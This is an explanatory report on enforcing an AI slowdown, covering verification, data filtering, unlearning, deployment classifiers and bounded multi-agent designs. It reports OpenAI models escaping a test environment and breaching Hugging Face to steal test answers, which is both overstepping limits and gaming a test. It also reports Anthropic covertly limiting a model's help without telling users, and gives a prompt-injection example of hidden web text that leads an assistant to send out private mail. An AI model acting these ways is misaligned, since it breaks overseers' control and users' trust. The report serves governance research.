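# Limiting what AI systems can do and how they are run, so that a slowdown could be enforced

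## What a slowdown would have to limit, and what makes a limit enforceable

A slowdown of artificial intelligence (AI) is a deliberate delay in the date at which AI systems reach a given level of capability. Many writers in 2026 prefer the word "pacing". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean control over when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction, whether the United States alone or many countries together. A slowdown would apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. To delay these models, someone has to limit something concrete, and others have to be able to tell that the limit is holding.

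### From training to use

A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Training sets or changes these weights, which start out random. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of a text (a token), and a program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This is repeated over trillions of tokens. In the next stage, post-training, the developer trains the same weights further on worked examples and graded tasks, so that the model follows instructions, writes software or works through long assignments. A rule that covered only pretraining would miss a growing part of the process. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that capability gains come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

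All of this takes compute, which means both the computing work and the hardware that does it. The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six FLOP per weight per token, so a model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inference, which is running the finished model to produce output, takes roughly two FLOP per weight per token and leaves the weights unchanged. The same chips can do both jobs, so no one can tell which job they are doing just by counting them.

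Some inference serves customers, and some runs inside the company, where models write code, run experiments and generate data for the next model. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude now writes more than 80% of the company's internal code (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). If models come to do the research that produces more capable models, and those models then do the same, the result is recursive self-improvement. Research may also take up most of a developer's hardware. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a hypothetical but plausible company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research (work meant to make future models more able) and 19% for customers.

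Internal use is also the stage that a government is least likely to limit unintentionally. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the Trump administration held back several releases in mid-2026, making Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for some weeks and OpenAI split the rollout of GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers. Rules about release govern who outside the company can use a model, but they don't necessarily stop the company from using an unreleased model to build the next one.

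A limit can apply to a model's abilities, the resources used to build it, or how people use it. Developers could train a model without certain knowledge, or assemble a system from parts that each lack some ability. A government could cap the FLOP used in a training run, or the share of a company's compute that goes to AI research. It could restrict a data center to inference or to approved models, or require a company to wait some months after training a model before using it for AI research. Chips that restrict their own use and inspectors who work inside AI companies would mostly serve to enforce such limits.

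These limits can be combined. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers already spread their safeguards against misuse across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage.

### Slowdown, pause and ban

The strictest slowdown is a pause, in which frontier capabilities stop advancing for a time. Lifland and colleagues describe a blunt way to impose one by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. They see this as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

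A permanent ban has no end date and no condition for lifting it. Few participants in the debate ask for one. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, circulated an open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and the Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 signatories. But the letter includes conditions for ending the prohibition, which makes it closer to a pause of unknown length. For enforcement, the main difference is that a six-month pause has to withstand only six months of improvements in chips and algorithms, while a ban has to withstand all later improvements too.

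### Proving a limit to a rival

Suppose a company decides not to train any model with more than a certain number of FLOP this year. Its managers can easily keep to that limit by not approving larger runs, but convincing a competitor that they have done so is much harder. The company can hand over its logs, but it wrote them and could have edited them. It can invite the competitor's engineers into the data center, but they might then see the weights, the training code and the customers' data. Even a complete view of one data center would not reveal a second one that the company never mentioned.

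The literature calls the company in this example the prover, the party whose compliance is in question, and the competitor the verifier, the party that checks. The prover must show that its declared work is what it claims and that it has no undeclared compute, meaning chips or data centers that the verifier does not know about or cannot see into. Even an honest account of the declared machines cannot establish the second point, because it does not rule out the existence of others.

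One response is to make the claims narrow. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* lists three examples: that certain hardware does only inference, that it runs a specific model that has passed agreed tests, and that a training run follows agreed code and data. An outsider would check only those statements, while the weights, the data and the test sets stay secret. One possible source of evidence is attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about what it is and what software it runs. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that builds such equipment, so it has a stake in the approach. It is still right that the verifier needs an answer to a particular question and can do without a full view of the business.

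Parties to a slowdown would demand proof that the others are complying because they are competitors. Axios describes a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but a lab or country that slows alone risks commercial and strategic defeat. Suppose a party gains G if it cheats and the others don't notice in time, and loses L if they do, because they resume at full speed or impose penalties. If the probability of timely detection is p, the party expects to benefit from cheating when (1 − p)G > pL, or equivalently when p < G/(G + L). Imperfect checks can therefore deter cheating, provided that detection comes early and has consequences. They deter much less well if a party believes that a lead in AI would be decisive, because G is then enormous and p has to be close to 1.

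Enforcement is simpler inside one country, since a government can order its own companies to comply and punish them if they don't. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require American companies to pace development today with almost no preparation, though preparation would make the rules cheaper and more effective. No authority stands over both the United States and China, so the threat of resuming the race has to provide much of the deterrence that fines provide within a country.

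### Four questions for any limit

The quantity that matters most is often hard to measure, so most proposals limit a less relevant one that people can agree on. Lifland and colleagues think the ideal rule is probably a cap on risk itself, for example less than 1% existential risk per month, but they concede that risk assessment is subjective, which leaves such a rule exposed to government incompetence or malice. FLOPs are easy to define but are a much weaker indicator of danger.

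Whether a limit can be enforced depends partly on who can check it and from what evidence. Compliance with the same rule might be checked using a company's own statement, the report of an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with access like an employee's), or signals from the hardware. An American regulator might accept an American auditor, but the Chinese government probably would not, so a method that works domestically can fail internationally even when the technology is the same.

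A party could get round a limit by using undeclared compute, by recording capabilities research as something else in its accounts, or by moving progress into a stage that the rule does not cover. For example, a developer under a cap on pretraining might improve its models through post-training instead.

How much confidence a verification system deserves depends on whether it is a design on paper, a pilot or a system in commercial use. Amodo is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification equipment and publishes the results, including the failures. Both projects involve real engineering, but they are very small compared with a frontier data center.

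### Why the subject became practical in 2026

In March 2023, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Few people expected a pause to follow, voluntary or mandatory, according to Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense then because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the models of 2023, which were too weak, but that extra time would be useful with current models.

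Two events in the summer of 2026 changed the discussion. On June 4 Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, on the condition that several well-resourced labs in several countries "agree to stop under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026). On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment. According to Nolan, two models reached the open internet and breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking.

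A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

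Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some coverage missed this, including Deseret News (2026), which presented the letter as a demand to slow development until humans can ensure control. Deseret News also reported 1,376 signatories by mid-August, at least a quarter of them anonymous.

The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but only a small minority of staff signed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) reproduces a count, based on LinkedIn figures for the size of each workforce, which found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The letter is therefore good evidence that many senior researchers are worried, but weaker evidence of what the typical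 employee thinks.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. In September Amodei went further and proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then global coordination. Anthropic committed to the first step, and so did OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown even though Meta's chief scientist had signed the letter.

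By December OpenAI and Anthropic, which both favor pacing, were sharing data on how fast their models improve. They still disagreed on how to measure the pace and when to slow down (Euronews, *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?*, 2026), so they had not settled what a limit would count.

### Halt, slow down, or neither

Some researchers want a halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China to stop dangerous advances until development can proceed safely, while keeping today's safe applications available. Nate Soares, of the same institute, found the July letter too mild because it describes a possible catastrophe in the language of ordinary risk management.

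Others want a slower pace but oppose a halt. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two spent making models reliably do what their developers intend could greatly reduce the danger. Altman expects progress to stay rapid but slower than it could be. *AI 2040*, a plan for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, would stretch the approach to superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

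Opponents of the pacing camp object for different reasons. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, warned that restricting access to the best American models endangers the country's position in a global race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The Internet Governance Project (2026) disputes that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful autonomous system. A third objection is that countries would refuse any monitoring that leaks trade secrets, so the United States could never be sure that China was complying and would have to keep racing. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* presents this objection in order to rebut it.

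## Models trained without certain capabilities

If a developer could train a model that served its customers well but could not do AI research, a slowdown would need fewer rules about how people use the model. To keep an ability out of a model, a developer can leave the relevant text out of the training data, steer what the model learns from that text into a few weights and then delete them, or try to erase the ability after training (unlearning).

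Researchers developed these methods mainly to prevent misuse, such as help with biological weapons. They therefore experiment with removing specialist knowledge, and assume the adversary is an outsider who has obtained the weights. Under a slowdown, the developer itself could have a motive to restore the removed capability.

### Filtering the training data

A language model learns facts from the text it trains on, so removing the text that contains certain facts should keep the model from learning them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapons maker would need. They had another language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The resulting blocklist has about 6,000 terms, according to a summary by EleutherAI, the research group behind the project. A program then searched every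 training document for these terms and flagged between 8% and 9% of the documents. The stricter version of the filter deleted all the flagged documents. In a milder version, a small classifier model read the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those that looked harmless. The classifier used less than 1% as much compute as the training.

The team trained several models from scratch, some with filtering and some without. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did no better than chance on biology questions when they had to rate each possible answer separately. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. The models were weak even for their size, though, and had no post-training.

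Deleting whole documents also removes harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document, and the training program either ignored the model's errors on those tokens or replaced the tokens with a placeholder. The largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. It scored near chance on medical exam questions and lost a little in biology, but nothing measurable in other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models. But the factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned, and restoring that knowledge takes far less compute than the factor suggests.

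Anthropic's filtering experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. This cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to the random baseline while preserving useful abilities.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

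Filtering depends on good labels, which are hard to get for web-scale data. The O'Brien team's classifier can catch 98% of the hazardous biology, but at that setting only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud and colleagues instead trained a 0.7-billion-weight model so that what it learned from 20 virology-related tokens went into a fixed part of the network, and then deleted that part.

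*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) refined the method. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on text labeled as about that subject, the program computes the usual adjustment to every weight but applies it only to the reserved ones. When the model trains on text labeled harmless, the program switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabeled text updates all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

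The method tolerates missing labels because the reserved weights start to specialize. After that, unlabeled text on the same subject mostly changes those weights too. In a test with English and Spanish stories, the model was trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million Spanish tokens.

The main experiment removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. It removed more of this knowledge than filtering out the biology articles did, and more than a strict filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The model did slightly worse on general text, about as if it had been trained with 5% or 6% less compute.

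*Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes an earlier, less successful attempt to use a similar technique, in this case to isolate sequences that a model had memorized. The technique made the model worse at general text even before the deletion, and the deletion made it worse still. Memorized passages may be harder to isolate than biology because they can come from any subject, but the result suggests that confining knowledge to some weights does not guarantee that it can be deleted without harming the model's other abilities.

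The newest version adds a separate module for each sensitive field. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion general tokens, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run yields 16 models, since the developer can switch each of the four modules on or off. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the field out of the data. When half of the data had no labels, deletion worked much better. The model then did only as well on the deleted fields as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% of the way for a model trained on filtered data.

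Even 60% is a modest loss, probably because predicting a virology paper depends largely on general English and general science. The loss is also measured against an unfiltered model of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that, in absolute terms, bigger models are still better at the removed subjects. This is a problem for a slowdown, which needs a limit on capability that holds as models grow.

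### Unlearning

Unlearning is attractive because a developer can apply it to a finished model. A common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), runs the model on text about the unwanted subject and adjusts the weights so that its internal activations move toward a random pattern. It also penalizes changes in how the model processes neighboring subjects and general text. The developer stops when the model's ability in the unwanted subject has fallen far enough.

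Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tried this and several other methods on public models with up to 8 billion weights. In the main programming experiment, they tried to remove Qwen3-8B's ability to program in Perl without much damage to its Python and Bash. When they edited all 36 layers, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell slowly at first and then dropped from 46% to 11% within six training steps, so it was hard to know when to stop. In three of five later runs, the damage to Bash exceeded the permitted limit before Perl had fallen far enough. They then added Bash to the material the method was supposed to preserve, but the same thing happened in all five new runs.

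Editing a single layer did less damage and kept it within limits. But training on eight examples was enough to restore at least half of the lost Perl performance in every run.

Newer methods may do better. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) reports more resistance to retraining than earlier methods, with almost no loss of general ability. But those earlier methods resisted retraining poorly. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that leading methods have allowed recovery rates above 88%.

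### Restoring what was removed

Filtering and localization resist retraining much better than unlearning does. In the Wikipedia experiment, further training on 13 million tokens of biology text returned the model unlearned with RMU to the level of an ordinary one. The model with deleted weights needed 92 million tokens, the same as the strictly filtered model. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of biology text, over ten times more than models with post-training safeguards did.

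For a developer, though, 300 million tokens is very little, about 0.05% of what the same models had trained on. The retraining took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good data, since the biology dataset and others like it cost more than $200,000 to make. A developer that filters its own data already has the removed documents. With the modular method, it could keep a copy of the module and switch it back on without retraining. These methods can slow down a thief or someone who downloads a public model, but they barely constrain a company that wants the ability back.

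A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the models a passage containing the answer, even the filtered models did well on the biology questions. A post-training safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal signals on harmful topics, stopped models from using the passage this way. But none of the models withstood retraining combined with a helpful passage. AI systems that do research look things up constantly, so gaps in what a model has memorized might matter less for AI research than for a test about pathogens.

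### Limits applied when a model is used

A company can also leave the ability in the weights and restrict who can use it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, separate classifier models screened requests. If they detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company can lift the restriction without retraining. Claude Mythos 5, which it offered to selected cybersecurity partners, is the same underlying model with some safeguards off.

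Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with frontier AI development, at first without telling the user. In the model's documentation, Anthropic cited a concern about "accelerating the overall pace of AI development", as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. AI researchers accused the company of secret sabotage, and it soon stopped applying the limits covertly, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic said flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog.

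Anthropic, a leading AI company, has already tried to restrict AI research ability in particular. But its stated worry was about speeding up other developers, and the restriction left the full ability in model weights that Anthropic controls and can use itself.

Classifiers also don't reliably separate dangerous work from ordinary work. Fable 5 returned from its suspension with a new classifier, which Anthropic said flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A classifier for AI research would probably do the same, since training a frontier model involves a lot of that work.

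### From pathogen biology to AI research

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of the documents, and fails for general tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can show without any special knowledge. A developer could filter out some of the specialist knowledge used in AI research, such as how to set up a very large training run. But much of the rest is programming, mathematics and careful reasoning about experiments, which a model learns from a large part of its training data.

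The subjects that researchers have removed so far were small by comparison. Biology made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia tokens, and the four sensitive fields in the modular experiment came to 1% of the general data. One of those fields was programming in Lisp, which the researchers chose because it is rare, and they left the mainstream languages in. The Perl experiment shows that removing one language can damage a model's skill in a closely related one, in that case Bash. Removing the ability to write training code while preserving the ability to write other software therefore looks much harder.

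Post-training makes this worse because it can restore much of an ability that filtering removed. For example, a developer could filter every machine-learning paper out of the pretraining data and then reward the model for solving hard programming tasks. Roland and colleagues do not know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation that their modules create. They also concede that a clean separation may be impossible with any method when the target ability overlaps heavily with abilities the developer wants to keep.

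Some evidence suggests, however, that programming as a whole may be easier to separate from language than one might expect. *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (2026) reports that deleting a small region of weights from each of three small models reduced their scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, to zero. The models still worked as language models, with common-sense scores within a few points of the original. Deleting the same number of similarly large weights elsewhere did not have this effect.

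But the deletion removed the model's ability to write ordinary programs, and a slowdown would have to separate ordinary programming from AI research. A model that cannot program at all would probably be safe to exempt from a slowdown, but few developers would want to sell one. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 had converted a very large codebase in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months. A model with that ability would probably also be useful in AI research, and none of these experiments tried to build one that wasn't. A developer might have more success with a system whose parts each lack some ability, since no single model would then have to be both useful and harmless.

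### What a verifier could check

If a developer claims to have trained a model without some ability, a verifier could start by checking the training data. Screening the data takes little compute; the whole filtering run for *Deep Ignorance* took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. Getting access to the data is harder. Several frontier developers say they filter their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman, a co-author, told Fortune (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive" because of competition and copyright risks. The verifier would also need proof that the developer had trained the model on the declared data and nothing else.

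A developer could use the training code to show that it had applied a filter or reserved certain weights, but not that it had destroyed every copy of the deleted module or would not train the model further later. So even a perfect check of the training run would not be enough without a check on which model the data center is running.

Testing the finished model is easier, because the developer can keep its data and code secret. A high score on a well-made test is good evidence that the model has an ability, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Proud and Fram trained a model to refuse geography questions, and it refused all 159 of them. They then had a weaker model suggest possible answers and asked the first model to judge each one, yes or no. When the right answer was on the list, the model picked it about 91% of the time. This showed that the model still had the knowledge,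 though the method would not have helped an attacker much, since the weaker model's most frequent suggestion was correct about as often.

To say that an ability is absent is to say something about every possible test. Proud and Fram express the requirement roughly as

max M_f(a(θ)) ≤ τ,

where θ is the set of edited weights, a is any attack within a given budget, f is any question format, M_f is the score in that format and τ is the highest score allowed. The maximum runs over all attacks and all formats. A verifier can only try some of them, and the best score it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum.

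Test results can also depend on the numerical precision of a model's weights. Developers often train with 32 bits per weight and release the model with 16, and the rounding can erase small changes. In the gentlest retraining attack on the Perl model, about 82% of the recovered ability disappeared when Proud and Fram tested the model in 16 bits. A verifier who tested only that version would have missed most of the recovery.

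Multiple-choice tests can also overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on a standard biology test with four options per question, where guessing would score 25%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

A better test is to retrain a copy of the model on the missing subject and see how fast the ability comes back. If eight examples restore half of it, the developer had only suppressed it, but if the model still does poorly after hundreds of millions of tokens, the ability was probably never there. The verifier needs access to the weights, or at least to a trusted facility where it can retrain them, and making the retraining a strong attack takes real effort.

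Filtering is the only one of the three methods that frontier companies commonly use, and they mostly use a basic form. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filters for sexual content and personal data and leaves tailored detection of individual harms for later. According to *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic has not used the modular method in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. Proud and Fram concluded that unlearning alone is not yet enough to show that a publicly released model is safe. Limiting a developer that still has the original weights is harder than securing a released model.

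## Systems built from parts that are each limited

A developer could build systems that have only the abilities their job requires, instead of removing abilities from a general model. For a job that requires more, the developer could combine several of these systems. Such proposals assume that an AI would need several abilities at once to cause a disaster, so a system that lacks one of them might be safe even if it is superhuman at the others.

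### A zone between useful and uncontrollable

In *Bounded AI might be viable*, an early 2025 proposal from the research organization Convergence Analysis, Mateusz represents each AI system as a point in a space with one dimension for every ability. Region D contains the combinations of abilities that would let a system have effects nobody could bound or interrupt. Region U contains the combinations that would deliver a large part of the benefits people hope to get from superintelligence. Bounded AI would aim for systems in U but outside D, an area Mateusz calls the Goldilocks Zone.

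The proposal depends on this zone existing. Mateusz calls this a conjecture and lists the zone's existence, size and shape among the open questions.

One of the examples, a laboratory assistant, seems to fit. It would read the literature, search for drug candidates and test them on cells or small lab-grown tissues. It would need chemistry and experimental design, but not a good model of human psychology or the computer skills to copy itself out of the lab, so the developer would leave those out. A person or a conventional program would check every experiment for safety before it ran.

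A second example, a software engineering agent, is much harder. It has to write and test software, but it must not be able to improve itself or plant vulnerabilities. An agent that can recognize vulnerabilities well enough to remove them can probably also plant them. Mateusz calls a domain high-risk when beneficial and damaging abilities are this hard to separate, and rules out automating AI safety research, except for subtasks that people can reliably check. Capabilities research is probably outside the zone for the same reason.

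The evidence for the conjecture is thin. Mateusz points out that AI abilities were uneven in early 2025, when OpenAI's o1 model could answer doctoral-level questions but could not play tic-tac-toe optimally. But the proposal itself warns that the unevenness might not last, and Claude Fable 5's speed at large programming jobs suggests that developers can't count on general models to stay limited. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is better evidence because it is very useful to biologists and could not cause a catastrophe on its own. However, it is built for one scientific problem, and most of the money in AI is in broader systems.

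### Dividing a task among limited agents

An AI agent is a model that a program allows to act, for example by searching the web or running code. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) proposes building large systems out of many limited agents, called bounded multi-agent systems. Each agent is deliberately limited in at least one of four things: information (what it can see), computation (how much it can work out), authority (what it may decide) and affordances (which tools and actions it has). A planner breaks the task into steps, a retriever fetches information, a coder writes programs, a verifier checks the results, and an executor carries out approved actions. A monitor watches the messages between the agents.

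Hyland and colleagues' clearest example of a danger is an assistant that reads private mail, browses the web and sends messages. If one agent does all three, hidden text on a web page can instruct it to send the private mail to a stranger. The researchers propose giving the three functions to different agents and putting a verifier between them.

Suppose a shop wants to write to every customer who has complained about a late parcel and give the new delivery date from the courier's website. The planner lists the steps but has no access to the mail or the web. One retriever reads the complaints and passes on only order numbers. Another, in an isolated environment, reads the courier's site and passes on only dates. The coder writes a short program that matches dates to orders. The verifier tests the program and checks that each message contains one order number and one date, and the executor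 sends the messages to the addresses on file.

Hidden instructions on the courier's site could still produce a wrong date, but they could not reach the complaints, because the interface accepts only dates. If it accepted free text, the instructions could pass through it to the next agent.

This works because stealing mail isn't part of the shop's task, so the interfaces can block the theft without blocking the task. Enforcing a slowdown is different because AI research would itself be the task. A planner could propose experiments, a coder could write the training code, an executor could launch the runs, and a verifier could check the results. Each agent would stay within its limits, but the system would still do AI research. To prevent that, a rule would have to cover what the assembled system may work on.

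### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Future of Life Institute co-founder Anthony Aguirre locates the most acute risks in systems that combine high autonomy, great generality and very high intelligence. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can.) Systems that lack one of these three properties are easier to manage. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A modest personal assistant can be general and autonomous without being very capable. A highly capable, general system can be passive, answering questions without acting.

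Aguirre would use liability to steer companies toward such systems. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if they were not negligent, and in some cases they would also face personal criminal liability. A developer could return to ordinary, fault-based liability by making a convincing case that its system is weak, narrow or passive.

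Companies would then have a reason to stay out of the dangerous region, but its borders are vague, and Aguirre concedes that hard lines are difficult to draw. Passivity is also easy to undo. As Aguirre noted in *Close the Gates* (2024), a language model can become an agent through a wrapper, a program that carries out the model's suggestions and reports the results back to it. A company could therefore claim the lighter liability for a passive model that a customer makes autonomous the next day, unless the law also covers the customer's system. Aguirre's plan does extend liability to a system's operators as well as its creators.

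### Human-like reasoning and prediction without goals

The startup Conjecture made a similar proposal earlier. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes systems that reason in the steps a person would use, so that their builders can understand them and keep them at roughly human ability. *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) adds that the company would build such systems from specific components, use language models sparingly, keep a person in the loop, and avoid autonomous agents and swarms of agents.

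Conjecture withheld most technical details because competitors were racing to build more powerful systems, and it admitted that its own approach was slower. Neither document reports a test. In December 2024, the company followed them with a roadmap for what it now calls "Cognitive Software". The idea has influenced later proposals, including Bounded AI, but there is little public evidence for it.

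Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, limits a system's goals but not its intelligence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced it as an alternative to AI agents. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, and wants to pursue intelligence while limiting the other two.

The core of the design is a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write without imitating them. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Separate code handles actions and withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would be too harmful.

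Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. In simplified notation, the bound is

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given score on the training objective, among all possible untrained predictors. C is the largest factor by which training could raise that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a predictor could cause a planned disaster only by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many answers. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards that coordination. Both expectations are plausible, but the bound depends on the values of C and R, which nobody has measured for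 a real system.

The work is at an early stage. Bengio and colleagues specify what the conversion of the training data must achieve but give no finished algorithm. Their argument does not cover agents built on the predictor, or several predictors that interact. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions and describes agentic extensions as current research. LawZero (2026) reports that Nvidia donated computing resources in July 2026 for training and evaluating core components at scale. LawZero has also published an experiment testing whether language models with 8 to 32 billion weights can detect disturbances to their internal activations. The experiment is relevant to whether a model can tell that it is being trained, but it does not test the Scientist AI design.

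Even a perfect Scientist AI would not slow AI development by itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists three main uses for Scientist AI, one of which is helping to build superintelligent AI more safely. A rule that exempted Scientist AI because it has no goals could therefore exempt a very good tool for AI research.

### Limited parts in an unlimited whole

The main objection to all these designs is that people can join limited systems into one that has no effective limit. It has four premises:

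1. Agents that each lack some ability can together do what none of them can do alone.
2. Joining them takes little work.
3. Companies that join them gain an advantage over companies that don't.
4. Outsiders may not notice when the joined system becomes dangerous.

If all four hold, a limit on the parts does not limit the whole for long.

Suppose that a system is dangerous if it scores at least 7 out of 10 in both coding and planning. One agent scores 9 in coding and 2 in planning, and another scores 2 in coding and 9 in planning. Each is far below the threshold in one skill, but if they cooperate well, the pair could score 9 in both. If a useful job also requires at least 7 in both, any system that can do it is dangerous, however it is divided. If there is no Goldilocks Zone, where a system is capable enough to be useful but not dangerous, dividing the system does not create one, and at best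 gives people places to monitor it and intervene.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind develop the objection furthest in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They think that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents. In their example, a group of agents produces a financial analysis that no member could produce alone. A coordinating agent asks one agent to find company filings, another to extract the figures and a third to run the calculations, and then writes the report.

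The same paper explains why people with no wish to evade a limit would still connect agents. A frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialized agents and then need software to send each task to the right one. Shared communication standards, such as the Model Context Protocol, make agents easier to connect. A better coordinator could also suddenly make a whole network more capable, without any new model.

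Competition adds to the pressure. Mateusz describes this pressure in an older proposal, Tool AI, in which the AI only gives advice and people take every action. Autonomous agents are more useful than advisers in many fields, so whoever controls the system has a reason to relax that restriction. Similarly, if a verifier slows every task, a company will be tempted to weaken it once a rival has done so.

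A joined system is also hard to recognize. A developer can test a single model and compare its score with a threshold, but Tomašev and colleagues think there may be no clear moment when a joined system crosses one. They suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks their members can't, across many fields, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of data. Finding them would require someone to see the traffic of the whole network.

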